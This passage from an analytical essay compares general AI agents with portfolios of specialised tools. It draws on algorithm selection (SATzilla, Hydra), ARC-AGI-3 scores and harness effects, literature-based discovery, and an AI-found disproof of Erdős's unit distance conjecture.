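None of these theorems gives a figure for coverage, but computer scientists have some practical experience with the question from decades of building portfolios of algorithms. In 1976 John Rice posed the *algorithm selection problem* of deciding which of several algorithms to run on a particular problem. *Algorithm Selection for Search* presents his model as a set of problems, a set of measurable features of those problems, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance. A selection rule uses the features to choose an algorithm. Drexler's matching of tasks to services has much the same structure.

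The best-known portfolio of this kind is SATzilla. It works on propositional satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers translate many planning, scheduling and verification problems into this form. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) explain in *SATzilla* that no SAT-solving program, or solver, is best on every formula, and that one that is better on some may be dramatically worse on others. Users typically tested all the solvers and kept the one with the best average performance, so they neglected solvers that were poor on average but excellent on particular formulas.

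SATzilla's developers first choose a set of formulas that they believe represents the ones it will be given. They run every candidate solver on these and fit a statistical model that predicts each solver's running time from features of the formula. When a new formula arrives, SATzilla briefly runs one or more solvers in case the formula is easy. If they don't solve it, SATzilla computes the features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla tries the next best. In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than thirty solvers, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

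A larger portfolio is not always better. Xu and colleagues note that removing a solver can improve overall performance, because the selector's predictions are imperfect and it sometimes picks that solver when it shouldn't. A state that keeps buying tools could have the same problem if its officials find it harder to choose the right one.

SATzilla also needs good solvers to begin with. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Hydra*, address this with a method that builds the solvers too. It starts with a flexible program that has many adjustable settings and looks for the settings that work best overall. After that, it looks for the settings that would most improve the existing portfolio. *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (2022), which applies the method to automated negotiation, gives the rule for scoring a candidate on each training problem:

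score = max(candidate's result, current portfolio's result)

A candidate's performance therefore doesn't count on problems where the portfolio already does better. The invented scores below show how much this matters, assuming that the selector always picks the best solver for each kind of problem.

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Its own average | Portfolio's average if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
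| Current portfolio | 90 | 90 | 20 | 67 | – |
| Candidate A | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Candidate B | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 83 |

Hydra would add B, although A is much better on its own. A ministry that bought the tool with the best average results would choose A, and would keep getting better at the first two kinds of problem while leaving the third almost uncovered.

Xu and colleagues tested Hydra on a well-studied family of SAT solvers. It consistently did much better than the best individual solvers and at least roughly matched the best portfolios people had built from them. But the gains can shrink quickly. *claspfolio 2* (2014) describes a similar method for answer set programming, another way of solving logical problems. The solvers added in its last three rounds reduced the number of problems not solved in time by only one.

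Hydra chooses each new solver to fill gaps that show up in its training problems, so a kind of problem missing from them can't influence the choice. The planner has the same difficulty with her list. A variety of solvers may help anyway. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) observe in *Hydra-MIP* that no single configuration of a solver is generally strong across a mix of problems when nobody knows the mix beforehand, so it is useful to have several to choose from.

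The medals show that SATzilla performs well on new instances. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of formula, because the competition divides its formulas into categories and the developers trained on formulas they thought representative. Performance can vary a lot between sets of problems, even within one field. In *claspfolio 2*, a portfolio of the best available solvers did better on one collection of problems than a portfolio of expert-chosen settings of a single solver, but worse on another.

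The selector can also fail on an unfamiliar problem when the portfolio contains the right algorithm. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out that when the training and test problems are kept separate, the selector cannot detect that the right algorithm is available. SATzilla has a backup solver for when it can't compute a formula's features in time. But if an unfamiliar formula's features are easy to compute, SATzilla makes a prediction as usual, and the procedure includes no warning that the prediction may be worthless.

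SAT is also an easier field for a portfolio because many of its solvers will handle any formula given enough time, so a bad choice usually causes only delay. Anyone can also check a proposed assignment by putting it into the formula. A state's tools have much less in common. If officials use a tool for predicting influenza on a fungus in the grain stores, more time won't help, and they may not discover the mistake until the grain has spoiled.

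## Whether general AI systems do better on unfamiliar tasks

The second premise is that a general agent does well on problems no tool covers. Testing this fairly requires problems that are new to both the agent and its developers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the most deliberate attempt to supply them. Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the games continue the series he began with his 2019 benchmark.

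### Games without instructions

Each game in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes in response. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, working out how the game behaves, deciding what to aim for, and planning how to get there. Instructions would reveal how the game behaves and what to aim for. Similarly, officials facing an unlisted kind of problem want the harm to stop, but may not know what is causing it or which changes count as progress.

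The designers tried hard to make each game new. The games rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and green never means "go". The designers also compared the computer programs needed to solve different games. If two games each need a 100-line program, but one program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too alike. To rule out luck, the designers checked that a million random moves would not finish any level after the first, which is a tutorial.

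A developer who knows that a problem is another ARC-AGI-3 game knows which buttons exist but not what each one will do, so these games are more than new instances in the sense used earlier. Most of them are probably new combinations, since the designers built them from familiar ideas.

*Schema* (2026) tests an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments. The paper lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for official evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition. Only the public games are available for general academic use.

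The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Later levels carry more weight.

Suppose a game has six levels, weighted 1 to 6. An agent that finishes the first three, taking twice as many actions as people on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21 × ¼, or about 7%. If it finishes all six at that rate, it scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from an agent that finishes the whole game but takes more actions than people do.

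### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The foundation's tests showed that people can solve every game. At the release in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, a figure cited by Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If that sum covers all 55 games, each cost about $470. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes.

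The rise might mean that models have become much better at adapting, or that the games have become less new to them. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, and can repeat this millions of times. The hidden tasks then resemble tasks the model has practised.

The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of the benchmark, which store colours as numbers. The foundation's test prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

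It is not known whether this kind of training helped Astra. Because it may have, a high score in September is weaker evidence of adaptability than the same score would have been in March, before developers had seen the public games.

### The same model with a better memory

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a task. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter of this kind made for OpenAI's models, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

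TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the better result also cost less, at $18,817. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Memory therefore mattered more in this test than the reasoning effort setting.

OpenAI had already seen the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company let Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had finished any level beyond the first.

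This kind of memory helps because a player who writes down that a key moved the red block, but forgets why she pressed it, may have to work out the same rule several times. Judging by its descriptions, the adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, so the understanding still comes from the model. The model and its memory together provide the ability to solve an unfamiliar game.

The harness's effect on scores mostly helps the case for a general agent, because a government would run its agent in the best harness it could get, and a good memory is useful for many kinds of problem. But specialised tools could also benefit from better memory. Differences between harnesses also make progress hard to measure. As TNW points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement.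 Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product and probably comes from the public games.

Even a perfect score only shows that an agent needs about as few actions as people do on their first attempt. The second premise requires that an agent can outperform people who have superhuman tools, which the designers did not try to measure.

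A bounded system can also cope with unfamiliar games. The foundation runs a competition for purpose-built systems and gave its first milestone prize to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck uses a small language model that turns the game into variables in the programming language Python, then writes and runs code to investigate it. It only plays games of this format, so it is arguably a tool. Competition entries must run on strictly limited computing power, so the prize is little evidence of how a well-funded system of this kind would compare with Astra.

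### Tasks known in advance

Experiments can compare general and specialised systems on tasks that developers knew about and could prepare for, or on tasks nobody prepared for. Most published comparisons are of the first kind, and their results are mixed.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a well-known case in which the more general system won. The company gave its o1 model extra training in programming to make o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Its engineers also designed a strategy by hand, in which the system split each problem into parts and wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part. The system then grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked them, and submitted up to 50 per problem. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants.

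A later model, o3, scored about 396 points on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal. It had no hand-made contest strategy, but had learned for itself to write a simple, slow program to check a faster one. When OpenAI let o1-ioi make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored about 362, just enough for gold. So o1-ioi had often produced good programs, but its strategy failed to pick them out.

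The result does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was newer and had much more training, including in programming. The contest also had only six problems. The result does show that a new general model can outperform a specialist built on the previous one, so a state that buys specialised tools would have to keep replacing them.

Narrow training does not always make a model better at its specialty, either. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models built from the same base: the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, a chemistry model and a cosmology model. Each model answered thousands of science questions, five times each. Llama did better in every field, with an especially clear lead in chemistry and physics. The questions that only a specialist got right were spread fairly evenly across the sciences, so the specialists had not gained much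 in their own fields.

These are small models, and exam-style questions may not test what the chemistry model learned. The study is a reason not to judge a tool by its label, but it is not evidence against specialisation in general.

The researchers also formed groups from 23 models. Larger groups were more likely to include a model with the right answer. But a group has to choose one answer, and larger groups usually chose worse. Most did worse than their best member. SATzilla's developers had the same difficulty with extra solvers.

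Specialised models had a clear advantage in a robot study. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tested each system ten times on each of 100 simulated household tasks, such as turning on a radio or cooking hot dogs. One system used a single model for all the tasks. Another used a bank of specialised models, from which the researchers chose a suitable one for each task. A third system added MetaBrain, a general vision-and-language model that watches the robot and suggests corrections when something goes wrong.

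| System | Complete successes | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 27.2% | 70 of 100 |
| Bank of specialised models | 40.6% | 80 of 100 |
| Specialised models with MetaBrain | 45.4% | 88 of 100 |

The developers, who reported these results themselves, knew all 100 tasks in advance and had 20,000 human demonstrations of them. If they chose the model for each task by its results on the same ten attempts, luck would also have raised the second figure a little. But a lead of more than 13 points is hard to explain that way, so specialisation probably helped.

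The specialist models still benefited a lot from broad training. In a test on 12 of the tasks, models that started from a general-purpose vision-and-language model succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 40% for models that started from one already trained on all 100 robot tasks.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, found a way to turn specialists into a better generalist. Their AI agents operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One AI model invented practice tasks of increasing difficulty, and another judged each step, so the agents could learn without human examples. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of five programs, including an image editor and a word processor, and another agent on all five directly.

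The specialists succeeded on 32.2% of the test tasks and the directly trained generalist on 30.6%. The researchers then collected 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists, trained a new model to imitate them, and let it practise on all five programs. The new model succeeded on 34.5% of the test tasks and did better than the relevant specialist on every program.

The differences are small, and the merged model had an extra round of practice, which may account for some of its lead. The tasks were also short (fewer than 20 steps for an expert), and people succeeded on about 75% of them. Still, the study suggests that a system can be made broader without losing skill. A state with five good tools might be able to combine them into one broader and slightly better system.

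Specialists and generalists could also compete for each step of a task. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market that does this. At each step, agents bid for the right to act if they judge themselves relevant. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. Agents that run out of money are removed, and successful ones produce modified copies of themselves.

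The researchers tested this market on financial questions that require searching company filings and the web. Most agents had one tool each, and the researchers added a generalist with all four. The generalist had more than one copy only briefly, around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists' instructions became more exact with experience, while the generalist's filled up with broad advice to be careful.

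This is weak evidence that specialists are better. An agent can win an auction without giving a better answer, and each agent keeps the bid it receives when it enters the market, even if its performance changes. All of the agents also run on the same general language model, so the experiment is about dividing one model's work between different sets of instructions.

The market as a whole did reach 60% on the financial questions, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool, but it had 30 practice tasks first. On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run scored 57.0%, ahead of 51.9% for a single agent without restrictions, but the market averaged only 43.9% over several runs.

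A state without a general agent is not necessarily at a disadvantage on tasks known in advance. It may do better with specialised tools, as in the robot study, or it may have to update its tools often, as the programming contest suggests.

### Tasks nobody prepared for

The simplest advantage of a general agent is that it can attempt an unfamiliar task. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a few broad abilities: writing and running code, using websites, searching the web and reading many types of file. They tested it on three benchmarks, which cover repairing web software, answering research questions and doing simulated office work in a software company.

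The general agent beat the best published specialist by 9 points on the repairs and by 1 point on the research questions, and also led on the office work. Most of the specialists could not have taken all three tests. The coding agents could not browse the web, and the systems built for research questions could not edit existing files. This supports the first premise at least as much as the second, because it shows that specialised systems could not do work outside their fields.

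But the three benchmarks were public, so the developers could choose the agent's abilities to suit them. The agent also got its best results using a newly released language model, which may account for part of its lead. The "specialists" were mostly software built around general language models, and their developers could have added a web browser fairly quickly, whereas a flood-forecasting tool would need much more than a browser to deal with a fungus.

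*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites more direct evidence from robotics, an evaluation called RoboDojo in which general models controlled robots on 42 tasks without additional training for those tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot-control systems in the comparison, but it had trouble with precise and fast movements.

If this result holds up, a general model outperformed systems made for robots at work it was not specially trained to do. But a ranking does not show how large the lead was, and a developer may have a better specialist system that it has not published. The tasks may also have been new to Astra only in that it had to control a robot, since a broad range of training text includes a good deal about kitchens and cupboards.

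MetaBrain adds a general model to a robot's specialised models. When something unforeseen happens, such as the robot dropping a coffee filter, the general model is meant to work out what went wrong and suggest another approach. Adding it raised the specialised models' success rate by about 5 percentage points. In the official competition test, which used hidden examples, a memory limit forced the developers to use a much smaller general model. Their system then succeeded 32.05% of the time, compared with 30.95% for a separate entry without the general model. So general reasoning may help specialised tools recover from unforeseen problems, but probably not much unless the general model is good.

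MetaBrain decides when to interrupt the robot and what the robot should try next, so it does more than a broad adviser that only answers questions. A state that used a similar system to direct all its tools would arguably have a general agent.

To test the second premise, researchers would have to give the same unfamiliar problem to a general agent and to a team of experts with excellent specialised tools, keep the problem secret from both sides' developers, and measure the harm each side prevented. None of these experiments does this. ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people who have no tools. The robot and software studies compare AI systems with one another and leave out the people who would direct them.

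### From games to emergencies

The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble a state's problems more closely than programming contests do. A contest problem may be new, but the contestant knows what form the answer must take and how the judges will score it. In the games, an agent has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. The games also penalise extra actions, which is realistic because a government can't try every possible response to an epidemic.

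Other features make the games much easier than an emergency. The grid doesn't change between the agent's moves, whereas a fungus keeps spreading through the grain stores. Each action has an immediate visible effect, but a treatment for the grain might take weeks to show results. A player can often undo a mistake, but a ministry can't restore a healthy harvest it has burned. A level also ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, which confirms its success.

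That last difference may be the most important. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate work in a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Astra's later scores make the first condition look less strict, at least for games designed to need very little knowledge. They are no evidence against the second, because the games give exact feedback. A state often has to act without such feedback. For example, if infections fall after schools close, officials may still be unsure whether the closures caused the fall.

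The games could also understate how useful a general agent would be. Their designers removed language and specialist knowledge so that a model could not succeed by remembering what it had read. In a real emergency, remembering would help. An agent facing the fungus could draw on what it knows about crop diseases, grain storage, trade and chemistry, and it might need to combine them to find an answer.

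## Combining knowledge from different fields

The third premise is that some of the best solutions and strategies draw on more than one field, and that specialists miss them. For solutions, this means *recombination*, or solving a problem in one field with knowledge or methods from another.

Combining knowledge from different fields takes three steps. Someone has to suspect that another field has something to offer, know both fields well enough to find the right piece, and carry the idea through, for instance by finishing a proof or running a clinical trial. An attempt can fail at any step. The French doctors in Panama failed at the first, since they never suspected the bowls under the hospital beds. A ministry with a fungus in its grain stores could fail at the second if it suspected that wine growers had dealt with something similar but didn't know which of their treatments would be safe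 on grain.

A state with good tools is fairly well equipped for the second and third steps, since each tool has the knowledge of its field built in and can do work in it. The first step is harder, because nobody gives a vineyard tool a task about grain unless they already suspect a link between the two.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an American information scientist, showed that published findings can together point to a discovery that nobody has noticed. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they are cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noticed that these patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily. Articles on fish oil, which nobody had connected with the syndrome, reported that one of the oil's fatty acids reduces both the thickness and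 the clumping. He proposed fish oil as a treatment and called this kind of missed link "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson was not a physician, and his method needed little medical knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes an early version, in which the searcher looks up the titles of articles on a disease and on a possible remedy, then lists the terms that appear in both sets. If the sets share a term such as "blood viscosity" but have no article in common, there may be a link that nobody has examined. Swanson also connected magnesium with migraine in this way.

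Software that connects fields by searching titles for shared terms is still a specialised tool, because the task is bounded. Swanson did his first search by hand, and *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* describes later efforts to automate parts of the method. A state could add such software to its tools and get some of the benefit of combining knowledge from different fields without a general agent.

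A link-finder returns far too many links. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* checked where automatic rankings would have put Swanson's discoveries. Ranking candidates by the number of relationships they shared with the disease put fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's syndrome and magnesium 166th for migraine. A more elaborate statistical measure put them 1,512th and 458th.

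Swanson may also have suspected a link between Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil before he began searching. *EpiphaNet* describes his search as starting from Raynaud's syndrome and leading to blood viscosity, then to fish oil, but *Extending the mutual information measure* says he did not use this kind of open-ended search. If he had both topics in mind from the beginning, his method supplied the evidence for the link but not the idea.

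The idea had to be tested on patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which doctors randomly assigned 32 people to take either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. The fish oil helped people with primary Raynaud's tolerate cold, but not those whose symptoms came with another disease.

### How often good research crosses fields

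A few striking cases can't show how much specialists miss overall. Brian Uzzi and three colleagues studied 17.9 million papers in "Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact" (*Science*, 2013). For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared the pair's observed frequency with the frequency expected by chance. They called a paper conventional if its typical pair was common, and novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than chance would produce. The table shows the share of each kind that became "hits", meaning papers in the top 5% for citations.

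| | Without unusual pairs | With some unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Less conventional | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a small unusual element. This gives the premise some support, but citations measure influence, not how good a solution is, and ambitious researchers may both read more widely and write better papers. Even in the best group, more than 90% of papers were not hits. The study also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material, so groups of people can do some of the combining attributed to a general agent.

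Benjamin Jones, an economist and one of Uzzi's co-authors, uses the "burden of knowledge" to explain why specialists might miss more links over time. As knowledge in a field grows, newcomers need longer to reach its frontier, so each generation must study longer or master a narrower area. Jones found in patent records that inventors were making their first invention at a later age, becoming more specialised, and working in larger teams.

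A team can make up for its members' narrow expertise only if someone includes the right people. A model trained on many fields can combine them without anyone having to choose the right experts, but so can a bounded tool with broad training.

### A geometry problem and a tower of number fields

The clearest AI case so far is a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you put *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? OpenAI (2026) gives two simple arrangements. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

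A finer grid has more pairs of points one unit apart. If neighbouring points are one fifth of a unit apart, one unit is five grid steps. Any point well inside the grid has 4 others five steps away along its row or column. It has 8 more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each of these points therefore has 12 partners, and the grid has about 6*n* pairs.

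Erdős took this further by choosing a distance whose square is a product of suitable primes. A distance of √(5 × 13) grid steps gives each point 16 partners, √(5 × 13 × 17) gives 32, and √(5 × 13 × 17 × 29) gives 64. Each extra prime doubles the number of partners, but the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow by a larger factor for each doubling. This gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The term C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

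Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is a step of length 1. Primes that split therefore produce unit distances. Erdős used more and more primes within the Gaussian integers, while the new proof fixes the primes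 and uses larger and larger number systems.

These systems are *algebraic number fields*, which extend the ordinary fractions with the roots of equations, such as √5. The *degree* of a field is the number of independent parts each of its numbers has. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof, which works roughly as follows for a field of degree 2*f*:

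1. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into *f* pairs of factors in the field. (The field containing the Gaussian integers has *f* = 1, so 101 gives only one pair there.)
2. For each pair, there are *k* + 1 ways to divide *k* factors between its two members. This makes (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations. Not all of them lead to a unit step, but at least (*k* + 1)^*f* / *h* do, where *h* is the field's *class number*, a measure of how badly unique factorisation fails in it.
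3. Each number in the field corresponds to *f* points, each in a plane of its own, and the steps from the second stage have length 1 in all *f* planes at once. Collect the numbers with a certain fixed denominator whose points all lie within a set distance of a centre. There are at most *C*^*f* of them, for some fixed *C*.
4. Keep only the first plane. It contains *n* points, where *n* is at most *C*^*f*, and each has at least *B*^*f* partners on average.

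If *B* stays above 1 as *f* grows, the number of partners per point is at least a fixed power of *n*. For example, with *B* = 2 and *C* = 1,000, a set of 1,000^*f* points would have at least 2^*f* partners per point, which is about *n*^0.1. The actual values are much less favourable, and the simplified proof gives an exponent for the total number of pairs that is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Any fixed amount above 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

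If *h* and some related quantities grow too fast with the degree, they push *B* below 1. The proof avoids this by using *infinite class field towers*, sequences of ever larger fields, each containing the one before, in which these quantities do not grow too fast. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. A large enough *k* then offsets the effect of these quantities on *B*.

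Most of these ingredients were familiar to number theorists. Alon and colleagues point out that others had already counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed field, and had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Those two problems involve spaces of many dimensions, where a field of high degree is a natural thing to try. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about a flat sheet. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, similarly said that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician", as quoted in The Indian Express.

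### Why mathematicians had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, argues in his contribution to Alon and colleagues that four unlikely things had to come together. A good mathematician had to:

1. spend a lot of time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number fields, and spend a lot of time on that too; and
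4. know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results would supply the towers.

The first two concern what people chose to work on and what they believed, the third is the suspicion of a link, and only the fourth is knowledge of the distant field.

Sawin explains why someone with that suspicion would probably have dropped it. The most natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger sets of its numbers. He shows that this only reproduces Erdős's result, whichever field you pick. Fields of higher degree don't give better results, so a mathematician would have had little reason to try a sequence of fields, and the approach looks useless.

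Jacob Tsimerman came closer than most. He had looked for a counterexample using a changing family of fields, but kept their degree bounded. He thought of increasing the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He would also have had to make many choices, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and it is hard to keep one's intuition while varying them. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here, because they can explore unpromising territory for longer without getting overwhelmed.

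The model's recorded reasoning fits this account. Arul Shankar, who read it, reports that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. It considered that extremal arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, which could be "a source of possible counterexamples". So the model itself took all three steps of recombination, including the first.

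Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, tries to measure how hard such a step is. Imagine a book of standard hints, each with a code of 0s and 1s, in which common hints have short codes. Find the shortest sequence of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If its codes have a total length of *k* bits and the expert then needs a time *t*, the difficulty of the proof is about

2^*k* + *t*

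The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of that length. There are about a thousand sequences of ten bits and about a billion of thirty bits.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This takes only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but he thinks it should count for more because it was so surprising. If a mathematician gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would count as log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of the number of different distances among *n* points would have needed a much longer sequence.

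He admits that this is speculation, but if he is right, the model succeeded by applying wide knowledge and persistence to a short series of fairly standard moves. That is partly good news for a state with tools, because people or simple software could also work through short sequences of hints and give each sequence to a specialist tool. A thousand attempts is not many for a computer. But this approach could not find a link that needed thirty bits of hints, and perhaps current general models could not either.

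Daniel Litt, who works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, considers why everyone might have missed a short solution to a famous problem. Specialists may have settled on a wrong belief, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. If so, he writes, the incentives that push researchers to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science". He adds that few such cases are known, but he expects more to turn up soon.

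### Whether two specialised tools would have found it

Suppose a state had owned a superhuman geometry tool and a superhuman number-theory tool in April 2026. If its mathematicians had asked the geometry tool to prove the conjecture, it would have failed, because the conjecture is false. If they had asked for better arrangements of points, it might have gone on refining grids. The proof depends on whether there are ever larger fields with bounded costs in which a chosen prime splits completely. Alon and colleagues describe the answer as an immediate consequence of known theorems. The number-theory tool could easily have found it, but someone would first have had to turn the problem about points into that question.

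Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the paper's authors, believes that experts like the nine who wrote it would have found a counterexample if they had worked together on the problem for as long as the nine spent studying the model's proof. However, she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group. Tsimerman had relevant expertise and looked for a counterexample without finding one, which is some evidence against her first claim. But he worked on it only briefly, without the other experts or a tool to do the calculations.

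Good mathematicians directing two tools could therefore probably have found a counterexample once they had decided to look among number fields, but they probably would not have decided to look there. This supports the third premise, although the mathematicians would have lacked attention and suspicion more than knowledge.

A state could also use a single tool for all of mathematics, which would know both geometry and number theory. Drexler lists theorem proving as a single service. OpenAI emphasises that its model is general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. But the published proof uses nothing from outside mathematics, so the case shows the value of breadth within a large field and gives little evidence about breadth beyond it.

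Researchers at Google have tested something closer to a mathematics tool. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for long proofs. Many copies of a model propose strategies, and others look for flaws in them. The harness then combines the strategies, keeping the objections alongside them, and records failed approaches so that later rounds don't repeat them. After OpenAI's result was public, the researchers ran the harness on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. It produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The draft uses towers of number fields and has the same central structure as OpenAI's proof.

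Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the announcement, so it probably hadn't learned the proof in training. But the researchers already knew that AI could solve the problem, which is a useful hint. They also say the draft rediscovered the strategy, which is a weaker claim than having a checked proof. With those reservations, the result suggests that a harness built only for mathematical work can make this link, although the model inside it is general-purpose.

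A state could apply the same lesson elsewhere by buying a few broad tools instead of many narrow ones. A single tool for plant disease, food storage and farm chemistry would be more likely to connect the vineyard with the grain store. Broader tools would find more connections, but they would always miss those between the most distant fields, which separate tools would cover. A tool broad enough to find every connection would no longer do one bounded kind of task.

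### Other mathematics written by AI

One famous proof isn't enough to establish whether AI systems regularly make such links. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI and human texts about the same 11 problems, including the unit distance problem. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length, from a pool of 58, and scored them all with statistical models he had trained on other papers. The score for connecting fields was based on 28 features of the wording, such as how a text relates claims, objects and methods to one another.

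The AI texts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on connecting fields (95% interval 0.17 to 1.46). They also put more emphasis on having solved the problem. The human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on explaining methods, 0.72 higher on stating assumptions and limits, and 1.09 higher on raising further questions.

Ding notes that he measured how texts present research, not how anyone thinks. The comparison may also reflect the difference between solutions and partial results as much as the difference between AI and people. The AI texts all report a solution or a substantial advance, whereas many papers on an open problem report smaller steps. If solving these problems required a link between fields, any text announcing the solution would mention that link, whether an AI or a person had found it.

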